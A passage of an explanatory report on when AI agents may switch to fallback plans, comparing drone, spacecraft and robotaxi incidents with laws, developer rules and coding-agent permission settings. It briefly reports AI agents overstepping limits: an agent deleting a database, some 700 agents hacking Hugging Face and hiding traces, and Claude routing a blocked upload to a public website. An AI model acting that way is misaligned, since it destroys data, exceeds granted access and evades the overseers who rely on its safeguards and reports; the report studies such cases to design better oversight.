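Repeated failures are easier to detect. *RELAY* (2026) describes a system that restores old software builds using fixed repair rules. It stops applying them when two attempts in a row end in the same failure, or when the next repair would exceed its permitted scope. If the failure still looks repairable, the system passes the case to an AI agent along with the full history of its attempts, which a person taking over would also need.

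Further repairs can make things worse. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) compares the chance α that a repair fixes faulty work with the chance β that it damages correct work. If *b* is the probability that the work is already correct, another repair is worthwhile only when (1 − *b*)α exceeds *b*β, so the agent should stop once *b* reaches

α/(α + β).

In a favourable test with a small model, repairs fixed incorrect work 42.3% of the time (α) and damaged correct work 2.0% of the time (β), so repairing was worthwhile until the work was about 95% likely to be correct. That limit fell to 29% in a stress test with mismatched prompts, where α was 32.0% and β was 78.6%. Both tests used small models, and current models should damage correct work less often.

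Tewari calls a related problem "patch debt". He assumes that each repair makes the plan slightly harder to manage, so the agent should eventually start over, although some repairs simplify a plan. But if three suppliers fail in one week, the problem may be the deadline or the price limit. Only the company can change those, so the orchestrator should ask before it tries a fourth supplier.

### While the agent waits

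*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes a pause from an escalation. A pause can have a time limit, after which the agent carries on, but an escalation lasts until someone answers. If a developer built a request for a manager's approval as a timed pause, the agent would go ahead even if the manager never answered.

Before suspending an action, the system has to save enough information to resume it. Tallam lists the exact request, a checkpoint from before the action, and an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. If the connection fails after the manager approves the order, this identifier can prevent the orchestrator from buying 80 laptops by sending the order twice.

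*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets an agent do other tasks or prepare alternatives while it waits for an answer. The orchestrator could prepare the software for installation, but shouldn't book a technician for a date that depends on the supplier. *AutoSwarm* (2026) checks in advance that whoever has to answer isn't waiting for the agent to finish. If the finance department releases money only after B confirms the order, and the orchestrator can't order until finance releases the money, both could wait indefinitely.

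The question should contain enough information for the manager to decide without reading the whole log. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) specifies an identifier for the decision, the question, the choices with a description of each, a recommendation and the supporting facts. If the choices change, the system treats them as a new offer, so nobody can apply an old answer to them. If A still held the company's 180,000-yen deposit, the orchestrator's message might read as follows (the details are invented).

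| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | How to replace A's cancelled order for 40 laptops |
| Reason for asking | With the deposit, B's offer brings the total to 2,130,000 yen. The limit is 2,000,000 yen. |
| Evidence | A's notice, a record of the call confirming it, and B's quotation |
| Already done | Nothing ordered or paid since A cancelled |
| Choice 1 | Order from B for 1,950,000 yen, for delivery by 31 May |
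| Choice 2 | Order from C for 1,900,000 yen. The company has not approved C. |
| Choice 3 | Wait for A to return the deposit. B's quotation expires at 17:00 today. |
| Recommendation | Choice 1 |
| If nobody answers | At 15:00 the question goes to the deputy. No order goes out without an answer. |

The manager's approval shouldn't trigger the order immediately if anything could have changed during the wait. In the system that Fatmi describes, an approval only updates the recorded state, and the software then checks the action again. *Right to History* (2026) takes much the same approach, because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime. If B raised its price while the manager was deciding, the new check should stop the order. The orchestrator would then have to ask the manager again, which is irritating but better than paying a price nobody approved.

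### If nobody answers

Designers disagree about what should happen when a question goes unanswered. *Right to History* treats silence as a refusal. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation decide whether to end the action or keep it on hold. *AutoSwarm* sends the question to the responsible agent's superior, along with the original request and the available evidence, and never counts silence as acceptance.

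None of these rules gives the agent more authority when a person doesn't reply. This is the most important property of a default, because otherwise the agent could get permission for almost anything by asking when nobody is likely to answer.

A refusal is a good default when waiting does little harm, but here the company could lose its last chance to get the laptops by 31 May, because B's quotation expires at 17:00. In such cases the principal should prefer a default that keeps later choices open. The company could allow the orchestrator to ask B to extend the quotation by one day at the same price, as long as this doesn't commit the company to anything. If B says no, the orchestrator lets the quotation expire and tells the manager and the deputy.

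## What happened where fallbacks were fixed in advance?

Drones, spacecraft and robotaxis can lose contact with the people in charge of them, or run into trouble too quickly for a person to respond, so their operators have to approve fallbacks in advance. Some have worked well, and others have failed publicly.

### Drones that lose their pilot

A pilot on the ground flies a large drone over two radio links. One carries commands to the aircraft, and the other carries its position and condition back. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a US Federal Aviation Administration notice to air traffic controllers, defines the failure of either link as a "lost link".

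The operator has to plan for a lost link before take-off. Large drones in the US generally need an individual authorisation, and the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations* lists lost-link procedures among the things an applicant may have to submit. At a minimum, the FAA expects the procedure to give the aircraft's route, the points where it will circle, its altitudes, how people will communicate, and where the flight will end if nobody can recover the aircraft. Air traffic controllers must have this information at their desks in its simplest form.

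When the link fails, the aircraft starts flying the programmed route. If it has the right equipment, it also starts transmitting code 7400 to radar, so the controller knows the link has failed. The controller looks up the procedure, keeps other traffic out of the way and lets the drone continue. If the drone leaves its programmed route, the controller treats the flight as an emergency. Some aircraft, such as the Global Hawk, instead transmit 7600, the code for a radio failure, and controllers have to apply the same procedure.

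If the pilot can't restore the link, the FAA also requires flight termination, which means deliberately ending the flight. Without that step, an aircraft that kept circling would eventually run out of fuel and come down somewhere nobody had chosen.

A lost link is a good trigger for a fallback because the aircraft can detect it without working out the cause. The controller also knows the approved route, so they can recognise a wrong turn.

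But the people affected by a fallback need time to react to it. In *Validation of UAS Contingency En Route HITL Simulation* (2020), Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues studied how controllers handled lost links in simulated traffic. They suggested that controllers should receive the lost-link information within two minutes, and that the drone should not turn until at least four minutes after controllers have its route.

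A fixed route can also become a bad one. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA study of lost links, calls for procedures that other pilots can predict, that work in many situations, and that still land the aircraft safely if the weather changes. These aims partly conflict. A drone that can fly around a storm is more likely to survive, but the controller can no longer be sure where it will go.

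### Spacecraft that stop and call home

A spacecraft near Saturn can't get help from Earth in time to deal with a sudden fault, so engineers give it fault protection, software that detects and responds to problems such as a failing computer or a loss of orientation. Often the software only has to switch to a spare part. If that isn't enough, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its planned work, turns off equipment it doesn't need, secures its power supply, points an antenna towards Earth and waits for instructions. People on the ground then find the cause and decide when to resume.

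On 4 July 2015, ten days before its only pass of Pluto, NASA's New Horizons spacecraft carried out a preset fallback. Its main computer had a problem while preparing for the flyby, so the onboard software switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft in safe mode. Controllers lost contact with it for about 80 minutes. A message and its reply took around nine hours in total, but the team resumed scientific observations on 7 July.

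Losing three days did little damage at that point. During the flyby, the same response would have been disastrous, because the spacecraft would have passed Pluto while it waited. So for the closest part of the encounter, the team used a different mode, in which the computer would try to correct a fault and rejoin the timed sequence.

Entering orbit poses the same problem. In 2004, Cassini had to fire its engine for about 96 minutes to be captured by Saturn's gravity, and a radio signal took about 84 minutes to reach Earth. If Cassini had shut down the engine and waited for instructions from Earth, it could have flown past Saturn before they arrived. Its software could instead switch to a spare engine and continue the burn.

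In December 2010, the engine of Japan's Akatsuki probe stopped less than three minutes into a planned twelve-minute burn at Venus, so the probe missed the planet and took five years to return for a successful attempt. A faulty valve had damaged the engine, so continuing the burn might not have worked either.

For a critical manoeuvre, engineers disable or change the fault protection responses that would interrupt it, and keep those that help to complete it.

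### Where a robotaxi goes when it can't continue

A robotaxi has no driver who can take over. If it can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". SAE International, which publishes the standard definitions for automated driving, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the definition doesn't require the remaining risk to be the lowest possible.

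Cruise, a robotaxi company, graded its cars' responses to faults by severity. A car with a harmless fault kept working until the end of its shift. A car with a tolerable fault could finish its trip under stricter limits and return to the depot. If a car could no longer drive reliably, it pulled over at the side of the road. If its main driving system partly failed, it slowed down gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and if that system failed completely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

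After a collision, the car either stayed where it was or pulled over, depending on what it had hit, which side of the car had made contact and how serious the impact seemed.

### The car that moved too soon

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise later gave California's regulator a report of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). The times below come from that analysis and from Koopman's reconstruction, measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

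| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

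The car's approved response to a frontal collision with a person was to make an emergency stop and stay there. Exponent found that the car chose the wrong response because it misjudged where the impact had happened. The sensors that locate objects for the collision system could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software calculated that she was beside the car.

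A second error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software concluded that the car still had to move. If either error had not occurred, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The car waited a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again. Remote staff connected a few seconds later, too late to prevent the movement. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, even if it blocks a lane, and shouldn't move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company's designers to get the cars out of the way quickly.

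A separate limit ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, and the software that monitored the car's ability to drive triggered a stop without detecting that anyone was there. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The limit helped because it relied on the wheels rather than on the collision system's mistaken finding.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 copies of the driving software. The company updated the part that detects collisions and chooses the response, and said that a car with the update would have stayed still in the same circumstances.

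Cruise also mishandled its account of what the car had done. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October and said this was partly because Cruise hadn't disclosed the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but that connection problems probably interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging. The car had sent remote staff a shorter video within minutes, but it ended before the pull-over began. A record that stops at the original failure leaves out the fallback, which in this case did much of the harm. Cruise eventually closed its robotaxi business.

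### The cars that waited too long

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis already had a fallback for dark traffic lights, which was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals this way that day. When a car was uncertain, though, it requested confirmation from a remote worker and waited for an answer before going.

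Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars sat at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The local transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

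According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most of the incident reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, so suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once.

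A simple calculation shows how a check that works on an ordinary day can fail in a blackout. Suppose there are *N* cars, each car makes *r* requests per hour of driving, and the remote staff can answer *μ* requests per hour. If the cars ask faster than the staff can answer, the average wait in hours settles at about

*N*/*μ* − 1/*r*.

Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car, so these numbers are invented. Suppose it has 800 cars and 20 workers who each answer one request a minute. Together, the workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so *μ* is 1,200.

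| Requests per car per hour of driving | Cars waiting at a time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few | Short |
| 2 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 500 | 25 minutes |

Doubling the staff would cut the longest wait to five minutes. Reducing the requests to one an hour would nearly eliminate that wait without hiring anyone. The underlying problem is that the requests had a common cause. A team large enough to handle hundreds of unrelated requests can be far too small when one event makes every car send a request at once.

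Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and its staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told ABC7 News that cars in such a region no longer need to ask before crossing at dark lights (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). One human decision about the region can therefore replace hundreds about individual junctions, but a mistake in it would affect many cars.

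Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall of Waymo's cars was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That seems mostly right, since the cars were following their instructions. But Waymo's engineers had written those instructions assuming that someone would answer promptly.

The incident complicates the rule that silence should never count as permission. A Waymo car that gets no answer shouldn't drive into the junction, but it can block an ambulance if it stays where it is. It needs another approved move for when nobody answers, such as parking out of the traffic if it has checked that the way is clear.

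Even a parked car may not be safe indefinitely. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday traffic in July 2026 and blocked the road for hours.

### Which lessons apply to software agents?

The four cases differ most in how well the machine could detect whether the conditions for its fallback were met, and in whether a person was available at the right moment.

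| Case | Activation condition | Fallback | Limit | Role of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | The control link fails | Fly the programmed route | End the flight if the link doesn't return | The regulator authorises the operation beforehand, and a controller clears the way |
| Spacecraft | A fault that a spare part can't fix | Stop work and call Earth | Engineers disable or change this during critical manoeuvres | The ground team decides when to resume |
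| Cruise car | A collision recorded as a side impact | Pull over | A driving fault stops the car | Remote staff connected after the car had moved |
| Waymo car | A dark traffic light | Treat the junction as a four-way stop | Wait for an answer if uncertain | Remote staff confirmed individual requests |

A company could apply several of these lessons to its agents. It should tell the people affected by a fallback about it beforehand, as the FAA does with controllers. If the finance department has never heard of supplier B, it may block the payment as suspected fraud while B's quotation expires. At least one limit on the fallback should also use different evidence from the condition that activates it. If the orchestrator switches to B because of a forged cancellation notice from supplier A, a check for a delivery already on its way from A could still stop the order from B.

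The company should also plan for all its agents needing help at once. One supplier's bankruptcy could interrupt 300 purchases on the same morning, and 300 separate questions would overwhelm the purchasing manager. The manager could instead choose one replacement supplier for all of them, just as Waymo's staff can now make one decision for a whole region.

A software agent can usually pause briefly before an irreversible fallback more easily than a car can. An orchestrator that waits ten minutes before ordering from B blocks no traffic and uses no fuel. The wait is well worth it if it gives the manager a chance to notice that the cancellation is false.

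The evidence behind a fallback is harder to transfer from robotaxis to purchasing. Hundreds of robotaxis use the same software, so engineers can rehearse one manoeuvre in simulation and study it on the road many times. The company might use its grant for supplier B only once, and a clean record in other purchases would be weak evidence that this fallback works.

### When there is no safe place to stop

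Despite the exceptions, a robotaxi has a fairly clear safe state: stopped, out of traffic, with nobody underneath. A software task may have no equivalent. If an orchestrator halts halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, some employees may be updating the old copy while others update the new one. The longer it waits for an answer, the more the two copies will differ.

A similar problem arises when one transaction involves several databases. A coordinating program first checks whether each database can complete its part. Any database that confirms it can must then wait for the coordinator's instruction to complete or cancel. If the coordinator fails before sending that instruction, the database can't safely do either, because another database may already have done the opposite. It therefore waits and keeps the affected records locked, which can hold up every other program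 that needs them, as a stationary Waymo car holds up the traffic behind it.

In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a partial solution for long transactions. They split the work into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ* and gave each step that might need undoing a compensating action *C*. If the work fails after step *j*, the system runs

*Cⱼ*, *Cⱼ*₋₁, …, *C*₁,

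which undoes the completed steps in reverse order. So the task either finishes or returns to something close to its starting point.

Suppose the orchestrator reserves laptops with B, pays a deposit, and later has the employees' old laptops wiped as the new ones arrive. It can release the reservation and ask for the deposit back, though B may keep some of it. But it can't restore the files on a wiped laptop unless someone copied them first, so wiping may have no compensating action.

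The order of the steps can make it safe to stop partway. If the orchestrator first copies an employee's files to the new laptop, checks that they open, and only then has the old laptop wiped, it can stop at any point before the wipe and the employee will still have a working computer. Waiting another week before the wipe would give the employee time to notice a missing file.

Some tasks will still have a stage, like an engine burn, when stopping does more harm than finishing. The company should have the orchestrator ask its questions before that stage begins, and approve a fallback that completes the work. For example, when the company moves the records to a new system, it could block all changes to them for two hours and have a second server ready. If the first server fails, the orchestrator can finish the move on the second one and tell the manager. The records stay locked in the meantime,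 so nobody can create a conflicting copy.

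## What do laws, developers' rules and products allow today?

The company buying laptops could look for an answer in laws, official guidance, developers' rules and product settings. The company must obey the law, and an authority can fine those who break it. Official guidance contains only recommendations. Developers publish rules and train their models to follow them, but the training doesn't always work. Product settings make ordinary software block an action or wait for a person's approval, regardless of what the model outputs. Most of these sources cover actions, access and stopping, so the company would often have to work out for itself how they apply to a change of plan.

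### European law: a person must be able to stop the system

The EU AI Act is the only binding law among the texts compared here. Its Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to notice anomalies, guard against trusting the system too readily, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context.

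These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the start date is 2 August 2028.

Annex III includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not buying office equipment. So Article 14 won't cover the laptop orchestrator even in 2028.

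Article 14 of the EU AI Act will cover an agent that screens job applicants. If the agent's usual skills test goes offline, Article 14 would let it switch to a different one without anyone's approval, but a competent person must be able to see what the agent is doing and intervene. The article requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An agent in such a system couldn't skip that step by changing its plan.

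Article 15 is more favorable to fallbacks. It requires high-risk systems to withstand faults and errors, and lets providers achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". That phrase most obviously refers to a second server or a safe shutdown, though, and the article has no rule on who must approve such a plan or what may activate it.

The power to stop an agent also has limits. The PocketOS agent deleted its database in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to have reached a stop button. The requirement that an agent stop in a safe state may be more useful than the button. To meet it, a provider whose agent moves records between two systems must work out in advance where the agent can stop, which is most of the work of writing a fallback.

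### Singapore's guidance

Singapore has published more detailed advice. IMDA released version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026 and updated it in June. The framework is not a law, and the law firm CMS describes the original version as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

The framework lists drifting from an earlier plan as a risk for agents. For work that follows a set process, it recommends giving the agent a written procedure instead of letting it define every step, and building the sequence into the software instead of the prompt. If the agent repeatedly fails to call a tool, the system should raise an alert. Someone can review a minor alert later, but a serious one might halt the agent until a person assesses the situation.

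IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached, or when the agent tries something new for which the company has no approval policy. The second rule would stop the orchestrator from ordering from supplier C. The company's grant needs a similar default for everything it doesn't mention.

The framework is less clear about supplier B. IMDA suggests human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments. Read strictly, this would require the purchasing manager to approve the order from B, even though the company had approved it beforehand. But IMDA also describes people reviewing and editing an agent's plan before it runs, and doesn't specify whether that approval covers a payment made later under the plan.

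One of its case studies suggests that it can. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims it may accept, and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. This is a grant in the sense used here, with a narrow purpose and a natural expiry date. The case study mentions no fallback, so if a transfer failed, the agent would presumably not be allowed to do anything else.

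In another case study, the automation company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. A failed connection between two systems belongs to the middle tier. The agent reads the logs, finds the probable cause and drafts a fix, but an engineer has to approve it before anything runs. In the top tier, which includes changes to security, the agent does nothing.

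Dayos lets its agent diagnose more problems than it may repair, much as Tate proposed separating authority to plan from authority to act. The tiers of authority depend on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, not on how confident the agent is.

IMDA's framework mentions fallback solutions in only one place, where it lists them with termination as possible responses to a catastrophic malfunction or a compromised agent. It has no separate category for ordinary alternatives, such as using a second supplier.

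### A checkpoint before every financial action

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), together with banks and financial technology companies, published a more specific proposal called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, it is meant for agents that may initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes SAFR's main feature as a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. An action should go ahead only if the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. The institution also keeps records so that it can review what happened and fix any problems.

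Under this design, a replacement step counts as a new action. If a payment fails and the agent chooses another route, the new payment has to pass the checkpoint like the first. A company can use the checkpoint to enforce a fallback's activation condition. But a check on one action at a time can still miss a harmful sequence, as Zhu and Wang proved, unless it also accounts for past and planned actions.

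The checkpoint doesn't have to involve a person. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that companies have already applied SAFR to payments, where agents carry out routine transactions within predefined mandates. SAFR also defines when human oversight begins.

Baker McKenzie points out that SAFR, a paper from a financial regulator, is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. A bank doesn't breach anything by departing from it when designing its agents.

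A mandate written in advance can also become outdated during a task. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB recalls asking a senior banker if a mandate could be updated while the agent was working. The banker found this difficult to answer and said it needed more analysis. Until someone solves the problem, a bank whose agent meets an unforeseen failure has to rely on the old mandate or involve a person.

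Pan argues for involving people selectively. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, while model usage made up 20% to 25%. These figures cover only one kind of agent, and MongoDB has an interest in companies deploying more agents. Still, they may help explain why a bank would want to approve routine alternatives once instead of reviewing each use.

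### What developers train their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, comes closer than any other developer's rules to granting agents authority to act without asking. Since late 2025, it has required models to act autonomously only within a scope that their principals have set out or clearly implied. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending up to a set limit), and when the model must pause for approval. It also includes a deadline, after which the model must stop unless someone renews its authority. If a task requires more than the scope allows, the model must ask.

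The Spec has no separate rule for fallbacks, but an approved alternative is part of the scope. For the laptops, the scope could include an order from B for up to 2,000,000 yen. The scope rule limits what the model may do after a failure but doesn't require anyone else to confirm that the failure occurred. A model that wrongly believes A has cancelled could therefore order from B while sincerely following its rules.

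Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It says that waiting for a person wastes time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as sending a question while continuing other work, or making choices that people can see and reverse. It also says Claude should be more careful just before a destructive action, because a pause is most likely to be worthwhile then.

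The constitution also covers obstacles such as a failed test, a refused permission or a confirmation step that causes delay. When it meets one, Claude should watch for reasoning that conveniently lets it finish the task, especially the conclusion that a safeguard doesn't apply in this case. Claude may report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified, which is much better than getting around the safeguard.

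According to another passage, if an agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself, and should check consequential approvals against other information. So if a sub-agent tells the orchestrator that the manager has accepted supplier C, the orchestrator shouldn't order from C on that message alone.

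Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for the models the company develops itself, is stricter. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described it to Reuters as a kind of constitution for the company's future models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail its task if completing it would break a rule in the code. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that the code counts any violation as a failure, to discourage models from going to dangerous lengths to finish.

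Developers usually train agents by rewarding completed tasks. An agent that gets a partial reward for finishing a task in a forbidden way has a reason to try. Counting every violation as a failure removes that reason in principle, provided the grader detects the violation.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists more of the requirements. Models must stay within their authorised scope and use only the access a task needs. They may not set their own goals, increase their access, bypass restrictions, hide traces of their actions from auditors or continue after their authorisation expires. A company that uses the models can adjust their behaviour in other ways, but can't switch off these requirements.

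None of this forbids a fallback. If the company has authorised the order from B, it is within scope. Leasing 40 laptops is more doubtful, because a reader could see it either as a new way to reach the approved goal or as a goal the model set for itself.

Microsoft has also drafted tests for the code. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, one test checks whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own. Reversing them would be another change that nobody requested, and someone may already be using the transferred files. A company that wants its agent to undo a half-finished job would therefore have to authorise the reversal as well.

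The three documents set aims for training, and a model can fall short of them. In July 2026, after OpenAI had published its rule on scope, roughly 700 of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft hasn't trained its current models on its code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

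### What coding products enforce

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area whose boundaries the computer's operating system enforces. In its usual configuration in early 2026, Codex could edit files in the project folder and run commands there without asking. It had to ask before changing files elsewhere or using the network. If a command failed inside the sandbox, Codex could change its plan any number of times without asking, because the settings restricted only where it could act.

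A user could also tell Codex never to ask for approval. While the sandbox stayed on, a forbidden command still failed, and the model received the error and could try something else the sandbox allowed. If the user turned off both approval requests and the sandbox, only the model's training restrained it.

OpenAI once offered a setting in which Codex ran each command in the sandbox and, if the command failed, asked the user for permission to run it again outside. OpenAI has since advised users to choose one of the other settings. The old setting had a weakness, because a command can fail for many reasons unrelated to the sandbox, such as a typing error, that more access won't fix.

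Claude Code checks actions against rules that allow a tool, forbid it or require asking the user first. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it, and a company's administrators can set rules that individual users can't loosen. In automatic mode, a classifier decides only on actions that these rules leave open. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for another approach. After repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

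Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which Claude may read files but not change them until the user approves a plan. After that, the software checks Claude's actions against the permission rules, not against the plan. Claude can therefore take a step that wasn't in the plan, as long as the rules permit it.

So neither product has a setting that names a fallback and the condition for using it. Someone can write both into the instructions, but they work only if the model follows them. A company with programmers can enforce the condition in Claude Code, which can run the company's own script before each tool call and let the script block the call. The script could check that A's order is closed before allowing the order to B.

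### Amazon's case for recovery without a person

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, starts from almost the opposite position. Its guidance for customers who build agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, recommends that agents recover from common failures automatically. AWS warns that relying on people for every recovery scales poorly and can turn routine problems into incidents, and it rates the risk of having no automatic recovery as high.

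The first measure is an automatic cutoff for every outside service an agent depends on. For example, the system might stop calling a service after five consecutive timeouts, or when half of the requests within 60 seconds fail, and then test every 30 seconds whether the service has recovered. This prevents agents from flooding a failing service with retries. The activation condition also doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

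AWS recommends a chain of fallbacks for each capability. When a tool fails, the agent should try another tool that does the same job, then offer a reduced service, and finally hand the problem to a person. If the usual language model is unavailable, a different model takes over. If several agents fail to coordinate, a single agent does what it can. Engineers design each chain in advance, and the system should tell users whenever quality drops.

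AWS also advises testing these arrangements every three months by deliberately causing failures in a system that customers don't use. It warns against recovery mechanisms that each work on their own but fail when several things break at once. Something similar happened to Waymo in the San Francisco blackout.

### The rules side by side

| Text | Kind | Authority to re-plan | Named fallback | What forces escalation | Who enforces it |
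|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Law, from December 2027 for listed uses | Not addressed | Backup or fail-safe plans, for robustness | Nothing in general, but two people must verify a biometric match | National authorities |
| IMDA's framework | Guidance | Implied by procedures and permissions | Only for catastrophic malfunction or compromise | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and serious alerts | The company |
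| SAFR | Voluntary framework | Within a predefined mandate | Possible if the mandate includes it | Triggers for human review | The institution's checkpoint |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Training aim | Explicit, within an agreed scope | Possible if the scope includes it | Any need to exceed the scope | Training |
| Anthropic's constitution | Training aim | Left largely to judgement | No separate rule | No fixed trigger, but extra caution before destructive actions | Training |
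| Microsoft's draft code | Proposed training aim | Only within the authorised scope | Possible if the scope includes it | A conflict with the code ends the task | Nobody yet |
| Codex | Enforced setting | Free inside the sandbox | None | Leaving the sandbox, unless the user has turned prompts off | The operating system and Codex |
| Claude Code | Enforced setting | Free within the permission rules | Only through a custom script | A rule that requires a prompt, or repeated blocks | Claude Code |
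| AWS's guidance | Guidance | Recommended for recovery | Yes, a chain for each capability | The earlier fallbacks have failed | The company's own software |

Software does not enforce the texts that describe authority to re-plan most explicitly. OpenAI's rule on scope covers sub-goals, side effects and expiry, but it depends on training the model to follow it. The product settings reliably control files and commands, but they don't check whether a plan has changed. The company using the agent would have to turn the authority it grants into rules that software can check.

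### Where the rules disagree

AWS wants agents to carry on and Microsoft wants them to fail the task, but they mostly address different failures. AWS's guidance covers services that are down or slow. Microsoft's rule and Anthropic's passage on obstacles apply when finishing the task would mean breaking a rule or evading a safeguard. An agent can follow all three by trying a second server when the first times out and stopping when a server refuses access.

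A timeout and a refusal both reach the agent as a failed tool call. Suppose the purchasing system rejects the order from B because the equipment budget is spent. A recovery chain that treats every error alike would look for another tool with the same capability, and might place the order through a web browser. Claude made a similar mistake in the case Anthropic described, when it couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried a public website instead. The software that receives the error should therefore send timeouts to the recovery chain and refusals to a person before the agent chooses a response.

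Even for ordinary outages, AWS and IMDA differ on when to involve a person. AWS's fallback chain tries a reduced service before asking anyone. That suits a chatbot, whose users would usually prefer a simpler answer now to a better one later. In the laptop example, though, the orchestrator would buy 30 machines and ask the purchasing manager only if that also failed. Under IMDA's approach, a payment is a reason for the orchestrator to involve the manager before placing the order. IMDA's approach is better here because the company never agreed to accept 30 laptops, and telling the manager afterwards wouldn't return the money.

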